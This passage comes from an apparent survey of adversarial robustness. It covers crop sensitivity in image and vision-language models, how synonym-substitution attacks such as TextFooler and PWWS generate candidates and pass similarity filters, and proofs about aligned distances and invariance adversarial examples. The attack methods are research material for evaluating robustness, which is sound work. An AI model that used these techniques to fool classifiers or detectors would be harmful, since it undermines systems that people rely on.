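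They trace the problem to two causes. The first is that most networks save computation by keeping a detector's response only at some positions, such as every second pixel. A detector that responds only when a feature is exactly centred on it will then catch the feature at even positions and miss it at odd ones. In one of their networks, these steps together produce a spacing of 60 pixels, so only 1 in 60² = 3,600 shifts is certain to leave the result unchanged. The second cause is that ImageNet photographs tend to show their subject large and in the middle, and networks learn to ignore shifts only for pictures of that kind. The answer almost never changed for crops that closely resembled training images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical crops. Blurring the responses before discarding positions helped, but the rate for untypical crops still reached 20%.

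### Average and worst case

These results seem to conflict with the common observation that cropping does no harm. Yang and colleagues cropped 1,000 ImageNet photographs by random amounts and measured the average loss of four networks, which rises as they assign less probability to the correct label. The loss hardly changed when they removed at most 20 of 299 pixels in width and height, and they concluded that networks are "crop-invariant".

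Both findings can be true. Changes that cancel out don't affect an average, and Srivastava and colleagues found that small changes to the window corrected wrong answers about as often as they made right ones wrong. If a crop spoils 30 answers out of 1,000 and corrects another 30, accuracy stays the same although 60 answers have changed. Robust error measures the worst case, so it can also be high even when most crops are harmless.

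Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, report both quantities for vision-language models. They made eight versions of each image, four with 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels cropped from every side and four with a black border of those widths added, then asked the same question about each. The questions had short fixed answers such as "yes" and "no".

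| Model | Altered versions with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 13% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 18% |

Even with only eight versions of each image, the worst case is more than twice the average for every model. It would be higher still if the changed answers were spread randomly across images. For GPT-4o, eight independent chances of 8% would affect 1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 49% of images, but the actual figure is 18%. The changes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of images, where on average between three and four of the eight versions get a different answer. For many of these images, the model probably could not answer the question reliably to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of questions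 correctly overall and 88% of those where no visual change affected its answer. This implies an accuracy of only about 56% on the rest, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

Some of the changed answers may also be justified. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that their crops rarely remove anything a question depends on, but some seem to, because the rates vary with the type of question. On another set of questions, cropping and padding affected 35% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the task was to understand text in the picture, 30% when it was to count objects, and only 14% when it was to describe the whole scene. But missing content can't be the main cause. GPT-4o's answer still changed at least once for 19% of images when they shifted the image sideways and moved the columns that fell off one edge to the other, which removes nothing.

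Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and may be more stable. Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol and its contemporaries, but they compared crops that kept the important object with random crops, so their experiment does not show whether these models are more stable across crops a few pixels apart.

### Crops that improve recognition

A crop can also help a classifier by removing background that misleads it. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, chosen because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, noticed that the object is often small or in an unusual place, such as a stingray on a beach. They cropped each photograph to a box that volunteers had drawn around the object, leaving out a few photographs that had several objects or that nobody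 could recognise. Their best model, a version of EfficientNet-B7, had 44.73% accuracy on the originals and 59.63% on the crops.

Removing the background accounts for only part of this gain, because resizing the crop also enlarges the object. To compensate, Li and colleagues reduced EfficientNet-B7's input for the crops from 600 pixels to 400. But about 71% of the objects spanned no more than half of the original picture, so most still ended up larger than before. Li and colleagues separated the two effects for ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94% when the cropped object stayed at roughly its original size, and to 25.17% when it was enlarged to the normal input size. By that measure, about two-thirds of the gain would come from removing the background. However, ResNet-50 started at 0% only because the photographs had been selected from those it misclassified, so any edit that changed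 some of its answers could only raise its score. This objection applies less to the EfficientNet-B7 result, since nobody used that model to select the photographs.

Removing the background can make a model's answers worse. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped their contradictory images to the unexpected object, seven of nine open vision-language models became less likely to give the answer that the image supports, by 4.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Cropping had no clear effect on the other two. The statements in this experiment refer to the whole scene, and an eagle may be harder to connect with a statement about a pirate's shoulder once the pirate is cropped out. A background that distracts a model on one question can therefore help it answer another.

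If S(x) included crops as well as the original photograph, robust error would rise when a crop spoiled a correct answer but would not fall when a crop corrected a wrong one, because the misclassified original would still count as an error.

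## Why synonym substitution is hard to define

Pixel values can change by amounts too small to see, but even the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. No word lies halfway between "highly" and "hardly", for example. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) concludes that an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text. A definition of similar texts therefore has to be based on meaning rather than appearance.

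### Counting words and characters

The text version of L0 distance counts changed words. In the review "I can highly recommend it", replacing "highly" with "strongly" keeps the meaning, but replacing it with "hardly" reverses it. Both edits change one word, so a limit on the number of changed words must allow both or neither. Comparing texts position by position also overstates the edit when a word is deleted. Deleting "highly" shifts the next two words one place to the left and gives a count of three, much as shifting a photograph changes pixel values across the whole scene.

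Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

| Original | Altered text | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can highly recommend it | I can strongly recommend it | 6 | Same |
| I can highly recommend it | I can hardly recommend it | 3 | Reversed |
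| I can now recommend it | I can not recommend it | 1 | Reversed |
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | 4 | Different |
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | 9 | Same, but misspelt |

The altered versions of Shakespeare's line come from Morris and colleagues. In every comparison here, the harmful change is smaller than the harmless one, so any limit on edit distance that allows the harmless change also allows the harmful one. Neither measure identifies a complete rewording as similar. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026) gives the example of "Kevin is allergic to pollen" and "Kevin suffers from hay fever", which share only the name.

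A change that keeps a text's meaning can still change its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which can change the label when the task is to distinguish modern from Early Modern English. For most tasks, however, a text that keeps its meaning also keeps its label, which is why so many attacks try to replace words with synonyms.

### How a substitution attack works

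*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the usual procedure for these attacks. The attack starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and lists candidate replacements for each word. It then ranks the words, usually by how much each one affects the classifier's output, and tries replacements in that order. After each replacement, it rejects the new text if it fails any of a set of filters. The attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels a text that passes the filters.

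Candidates come from three main sources:

- WordNet is a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word.
- An embedding space represents each word as a vector, and the candidates are the word's nearest neighbours. Ordinary word embeddings depend on which words appear nearby, so "hot" and "cold" end up close together because both occur in sentences like "the water is hot", as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which someone has adjusted with existing word lists to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
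- A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Its best guesses become the candidates. This favours words that fit the gap, but "hardly" fits the gap in "I can ___ recommend it" as well as "highly" does.

The filters mostly use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One filter compares the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Another compares embeddings of the whole sentence, or of a few words on either side of the replacement, before and after the substitution. These embeddings usually come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network. Some attacks also run a grammar checker, LanguageTool.

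The table shows the settings of five attacks. The settings for the first four follow the descriptions in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). The fifth, TFAdjusted, is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Candidates | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Grammar checker |
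|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | None | No |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest embedding neighbours | 0.5 | 0.878 | No |
| BERT-Attack | 48 guesses by BERT | None | 0.2 | No |
| BAE | 50 guesses by BERT | None | 0.936 | No |
| TFAdjusted | 50 nearest embedding neighbours | 0.9 | 0.98 | Yes |

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

WordNet can supply candidate substitutes, but it lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS merges the two sets, so it could turn the review into "I highly urge it".

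Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a version of BERT that sorts news items into four topics. Of the 26,600 words replaced, only 20.2% received a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75.4% received one for the wrong sense. Most of the rest became another form of the same word, such as a different tense. In one item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage".

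A program chose the sense of each word for these figures, and it will sometimes have been wrong. A synonym in the wrong sense may also leave the correct label unchanged. "I highly urge it" is odd English but still a positive review, and the item about the politician is still world news. The figures therefore measure how often PWWS uses a real synonym, not how often it changes the correct label.

The other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms. For words that TextFooler had replaced in the same news dataset, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates by each method and used WordNet to sort them by type. The table gives the average number of each type.

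| Source of 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means that an attack finds fewer than one right-sense synonym for every four words it tries to replace. Some of the words under "everything else" may still be acceptable, because WordNet does not list every word that would work in a given sentence. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate these words. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) argues that a good replacement has to fit its context but need not be a strict synonym. Many of the words under "everything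 else" are clearly unsuitable, however. In a news item about private spaceflight, TextFooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

### What the filters let through

Bad candidates would do little harm if the filters removed them. Chiang and Lee tested how well the word-similarity filter separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements. At any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for guessing, which assumes there are as many right-sense synonyms as other replacements.

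The filter scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The last score is so low because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms and keep changes of tense or number, many of which make the sentence ungrammatical.

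The sentence filter did worse. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and measured how similar the result was to the original. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, and synonyms that fit the word's sense in context scored no higher than those for a different sense. Even with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The Universal Sentence Encoder evidently gives similar embeddings to any two sentences that share most of their words, and Chiang and Lee found the same behaviour in other encoders.

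Newer encoders separate synonyms from antonyms somewhat better. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured the angle between the embeddings of an original and an altered sentence, where a smaller angle means a higher cosine similarity. With SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder, the average angle was 18.1° for a synonym swap and 27.2° for an antonym swap. With the language model LLaMA3, the angles were 12.4° and 17.0°. But paraphrases of the whole sentence averaged 42.6° for SBERT and 27.2° for LLaMA3. For all seven models tested, the average paraphrase was further from the original than the average antonym swap, so a threshold loose enough to accept a typical paraphrase would also accept a typical antonym swap.

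*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compared paraphrases of sentences with edits meant to change their meaning. For example, "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" was paraphrased as "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", while the edit changed "need" to "don't need". Across 29 embedding models, the edited sentence scored at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase did in 29% of cases when the edit added a negation and 31% when it used an antonym. Two people checked 200 of the edits and agreed that almost all changed the meaning. The best model made far fewer mistakes than the worst, so the choice of model matters, but an attacker can search for sentences that the chosen model gets wrong.

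Grammar checking has similar gaps. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

### How readers judge the results

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate whether individual word replacements preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For each of four attacks, workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 with some of the surrounding text.

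| Attack | Average rating without context | Average rating in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's ratings dropped when workers saw the context, as we would expect if it often picks synonyms in the wrong sense. BAE has the lowest ratings despite its strict sentence filter, which supports the finding that sentence similarity is a poor guide to meaning.

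Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues also estimated how often every replacement in a successful attack is acceptable. If each replacement is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so the probability falls to 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. After averaging over the number of words each attack replaced, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

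They regard this estimate as generous, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several odd words in it. It could also be too harsh, because acceptable replacements may cluster in texts whose words have many close synonyms. There would then be more fully valid attacks than the formula predicts.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about labels as well as meaning. They showed 378 people film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks. Readers gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. Accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 55.4%, not far above guessing, for BAE and CLARE, which are both based on masked language models. For four of the attacks, including TextFooler at 85.9%, accuracy did not differ significantly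 from that for unaltered reviews.

TextFooler's result seems to contradict the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that only about 4% of its successful attacks are valid. The two studies used different texts, but they probably disagree mainly because they applied different standards. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average rating was 2.47 out of 4, so readers could tell that a review was still positive even when the attack had distorted what it said. Robust error depends only on the label, so most of TextFooler's successes on reviews count as real mistakes by the classifier, even though very few are real synonym substitutions.

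Readers also often noticed the changes. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words. They saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the attacked texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Texts with more altered words seemed more suspicious and less clear, but readers were no more likely to mislabel them. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether the label stays the same, even for texts that real attacks produce.

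### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tested whether better thresholds could solve the problem. They first asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. They asked about meaning rather than similarity because people may call two sentences similar just for sharing most of their words. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". An older attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. They then used further ratings to set the thresholds for TFAdjusted at levels where people would generally agree that the meaning was preserved. With these thresholds, people did generally agree, but the attack rarely succeeded against BERT any more.

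| Reviews | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word filter caused most of the fall in success rate. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, removing this filter raised TFAdjusted's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%. Removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%, which is unsurprising because the checker misses many wrong verb forms.

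Differences in filters can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because its definition of an acceptable change was looser, not because it had a better way of searching for replacements. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, GeneticAttack's was slightly more successful.

Hauser and colleagues objected that the thresholds in TFAdjusted rule out some replacements that people accept, so they tried more moderate thresholds. They also found a flaw in the version of TextFooler they tested. After each replacement, it compared the new text with the text from the previous step instead of the original, so the text could drift further from the original with every step.

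| Filters for TextFooler | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Word 0.5, sentence 0.878, compared with previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Word 0.5, sentence 0.878, compared with original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.85, compared with original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.90, compared with original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word 0.8, sentence 0.90, compared with original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

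Correcting the comparison had a larger effect than any later change to the thresholds. There is no agreed way to choose between these rows, so the same classifier could be called fragile or fairly robust depending on the row.

### Sturdy models or weak attacks

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. They think many attacks succeed by giving the model poor data, and word frequencies support this. The words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the AG News training set, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. Training BERT on texts with random replacements from the same embedding space reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, without a noticeable loss of accuracy on unaltered texts.

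It is also possible that valid attacks are common but current methods rarely find them, and Chiang and Lee leave both possibilities open. Some valid attacks certainly exist. In one successful TFAdjusted attack, BERT correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films". Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often makes changes of this kind and that many are ungrammatical, so they don't count them as valid synonym substitutions. But a wrong word ending rarely makes a negative review positive, so BERT's new label is still wrong.

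Searching the same candidates more thoroughly does not seem to find many more successful attacks. With the strict filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and TextFooler's on 10.6%, although GeneticAttack's queried the model more than 160 times as often. The candidates are a more serious limitation. Few of them are synonyms in the right sense, the strict filters reject some acceptable words, and replacing single words cannot produce most paraphrases. Low success rates therefore show that BERT withstands most of the acceptable changes these attacks can make, but not that it withstands most changes that keep the meaning. Even certified robustness over a list of substitutions would cover only the words on that list.

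### Substitutions by large language models

Many recent studies still use the older methods. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks large language models with replacements from counter-fitted embeddings and calls each one "a previously vetted synonym", although Chiang and Lee found that hardly any neighbours in such embeddings are synonyms of the original word in its intended sense. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word. Matching the part of speech does not distinguish "commend" from "urge", since both are verbs.

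Such replacements can make a model look less robust than it is. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 mark short answers to school science questions. Random synonym substitution harmed its performance more than typing errors or paraphrases did. The researchers examined two answers that the model had accepted before the substitution and rejected afterwards. One had changed from "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", which was no longer correct, and the other had become too garbled to follow. The model was right to reject the alarm answer, but this lowered its accuracy score because the test still used the original label.

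Large language models could propose better replacements because they can use the whole sentence to identify the intended sense of a word. *FDLLM* (2025), a study of identifying which model wrote a text, uses one to suggest synonyms for rare words in context. There is also some evidence that language models preserve meaning well when rewriting longer passages. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models altered personal statements under instructions to keep the meaning, and 349 other people judged whether the results followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human versions, nearly a quarter of the total, but did not need to exclude any model versions. However, a rewrite can be consistent with the summary and still change details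 that the summary leaves out.

Language models can also check whether a rewrite preserves meaning. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used six models to rewrite human texts in 36 ways to fool AI-text detectors. GPT-4o rated how well a sample of the rewrites preserved meaning, and the averages for the different methods ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people read 300 pairs of originals and rewrites, and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. But a rewrite can meet that standard without having the same meaning, as when "I can highly recommend it" becomes "I can hardly recommend it".

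## Why a correct similarity measure is as hard to build as the classifier

For both images and text, the measures described so far rank some harmful changes as smaller than some harmless ones. Tramèr and colleagues worked out what a measure without this fault would have to do, and proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### Distances aligned with the oracle

Let dist(a, b) be any rule that gives a number to a pair of inputs, with smaller numbers for more similar pairs. Tramèr and colleagues call it aligned with the oracle O if, for all inputs x, x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

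dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A correct similarity measure must place every input with the same label as x closer to x than any input with a different label. If the task is to separate cats from dogs, a grey cat on a red sofa has to be closer to a ginger cat in a garden than to a dog on the same sofa.

With such a distance, we could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example per class. Let a₁ be any photograph of a cat and a₂ any photograph of a dog. To label a new photograph q, we compare dist(q, a₁) with dist(q, a₂) and give q the label of the closer example. If q shows a cat, it has the same label as a₁ and a different label from a₂, so alignment guarantees that a₁ is closer and q is labelled "cat". The same reasoning works for dogs, and for any number of classes. ImageNet would need only a thousand labelled examples. If the oracle can also answer "garbage", we add one garbage example.

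Conversely, a perfect classifier f gives us an aligned distance dist(a, b), which is 0 if f(a) = f(b) and 1 otherwise. A solution to either problem therefore gives us a solution to the other with hardly any extra work.

This result applies only to exact alignment over all possible inputs, and it does not prove that either problem is unsolvable. Approximately aligned distances are easy to find. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model labels 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly, so for at least 99% of pairs of such images, the zero-one distance built from it correctly indicates whether the two share a label. But a distance used to test a classifier has to come from somewhere other than that classifier. If we tested the CIFAR-10 model with its own distance, an altered image would count as similar to the original exactly when the model gave both the same label, so the test could never find an adversarial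 example.

Alignment also requires more than most definitions of similarity are meant to capture. A rule that recognises harmless edits of one photograph does not have to place the ginger cat near the grey one. The lemma allows such rules, as long as they are reliable around the inputs that matter.

No single distance is aligned with every task. Let x be a cat indoors, let a be a cat outdoors, and let b be a dog indoors. Separating cats from dogs requires dist(x, a) < dist(x, b), but separating indoor from outdoor scenes requires dist(x, b) < dist(x, a).

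### Choosing a radius for a misaligned distance

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label, leaving out changes that turn it into garbage. Let x₂ be the input that this change produces. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but is at least as far away as x₂. For simplicity, suppose it is farther. Any radius ε then causes one of two problems:

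- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. A classifier can meet the robustness requirement and still get x₁ wrong. This would be a sensitivity adversarial example, a changed input whose true label stays the same while the model's answer changes.
- If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. A classifier that keeps its answer throughout the ball gives x₂ the label of x, which is wrong. This is an invariance adversarial example, a changed input whose true label changes while the model's answer stays the same.

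The earlier four-pixel picture shows both problems, because the harmless change was larger than the harmful one. An L2 ball of radius 0.2 leaves out the harmless change, and a ball of radius 0.4 includes both changes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. A thousand of its output numbers determine the label, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the thousand numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A related attack on a standard network, ResNet-152, gave similar results.

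These networks had no robustness training, so excessive invariance has other causes too. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence available. Their definition sets no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues add a limit because they consider only the model's final label, and an unlimited attack on that is trivial. An attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with any unaltered 3 that the model misclassifies as an 8.

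A classifier that gives every input the same label is the extreme case, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. No change to the input can alter the label, so the classifier has no sensitivity adversarial examples, but it is useless. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust by L∞ distance. But it also removes grey strokes just below half brightness, so a 1 and a 4 that people easily tell apart can become the same picture.

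### Experiments on handwritten digits

To test whether real models have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. Their program searched for the training image of another digit that came closest to the original after a small rotation, shift, shear or change of size. For L0, it then copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter into the original. In one case, this turned an 8 into a 3. For L∞, it moved each pixel towards the other image by at most ε. A member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand.

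Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. The table gives the share of altered images for which at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new label.

| Attack | L∞ radius | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated, L0 | – | 55% |
| Automated, L∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, L∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

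The successful L0 attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the automatically generated examples that people had labeled differently from the originals. The next table compares three of these models. "Robust accuracy" is accuracy under an ordinary attack, scored against the original labels. "Agreement" is how often the model gave the same new label that people gave.

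| Model | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement, L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two robust models agree with people less often than the undefended one does. The figures for radius 0.3 come from few images, because only about a fifth of those attacks changed people's labels. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models at radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on these examples. Even a model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did on examples at 0.3 and above. The harmful invariance therefore extended beyond the training radius, although ordinary robustness hardly does. The model trained at 0.3, for instance,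 has a robust accuracy of only 7% at 0.4.

Certification does not prevent the problem. Zhang and colleagues had certified a model at L∞ radius 0.4 for 87% of MNIST test images. On all 100 automated examples at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. We would expect these figures from a model that almost never changes its answer, since people's labels had changed on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees the original label on images that people now label differently.

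### How an overly robust model can pass its tests

A model can ignore changes that matter to people and still label ordinary test images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. The first, x₁, is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is either 1 or −1. In general, x₂ is almost useless for predicting the label, but in the curated dataset used for training and testing, it has the same sign as x₁ in, say, 95% of cases.

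Two classifiers are tested at L∞ radius 0.99. The first uses the sign of x₁ and is always right. An attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes both the true label and the classifier's answer. Robust error still compares that answer with the original label, so this perfect classifier gets a robust accuracy of 0%. The second uses the sign of x₂, which no change below 1 can reverse, so it gets 95%. Anyone choosing by robust accuracy would pick the wrong classifier, and ordinary test data would not reveal the mistake because it contains no altered inputs.

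MNIST has features like x₂, such as the number of pixels above half brightness. This number should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is a fairly good one, even after L∞ changes of 0.4. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits should make such clues less reliable. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

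### Evidence beyond MNIST

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, so the problem may not affect ordinary photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models robust at large radii. They expect the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as robustness improves.

Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet image took an L2 change of size 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry in another took a change of size 22. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that is robust to every L2 change of size 22 would have to give the strawberry image the same label as the hermit crab image. The same problem is bound to occur in any dataset with small objects. An object 11 pixels square has 3 × 121 = 363 colour values, each of which can change by at most 1, so replacing it never takes an L2 change larger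 than √363 ≈ 19.

These changes are more than three times as large as any allowed by the standard ImageNet L∞ radius of 4/255. They show that the dilemma exists for photographs, but not that current ImageNet benchmarks use too large a radius.

The evidence is more direct for CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255. As described earlier, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* judged 727 of 2,629 attacked images invalid. The three human raters' average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so the originals were not simply too blurry or strange to recognise. The study also trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and predicted from the trend that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. That is close to its estimate of 90.46% for people. The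 match could be partly luck, given the few raters and the long extrapolation, but invalid images would explain the limits for both models and people.

However, the study didn't count invariance adversarial examples, which are images on which the model keeps the original label after people have changed theirs. The raters saw only attacked images that the model had labelled "wrongly", so any invariance adversarial examples would be among the other 7,371. The study shows that the ball can contain images with a different label, so such mistakes are possible at this radius, but it doesn't show how common they are.

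Networks also accept many images as examples of a class when people would not. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% probability to a class such as "cat". By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because people would recognise many cat pictures unlike the photographs in the dataset, and images that start as noise are bound to vary in many directions. Even so, people would not call the noise a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a less varied set of images, though even the most robust were still far from the figure for photographs.

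### A limit that applies to every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit that covers people as well as networks. They consider all possible images of n × n pixels with h colour channels, stored with a fixed number of bits. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. For any classifier and any c > 0, the share of images in an interesting class that withstand every change of p-norm size

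(2 + c√h × n)^(1/max(p, 1))

is less than 2e^(−2c²). Here p = 0 stands for L0 distance.

For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, setting this share to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63. At least 99% of the images in any interesting class can then be moved out of it by changing at most 633 of their 150,528 values. For 8-bit images, a second theorem in the paper gives an L2 distance of about 6.3.

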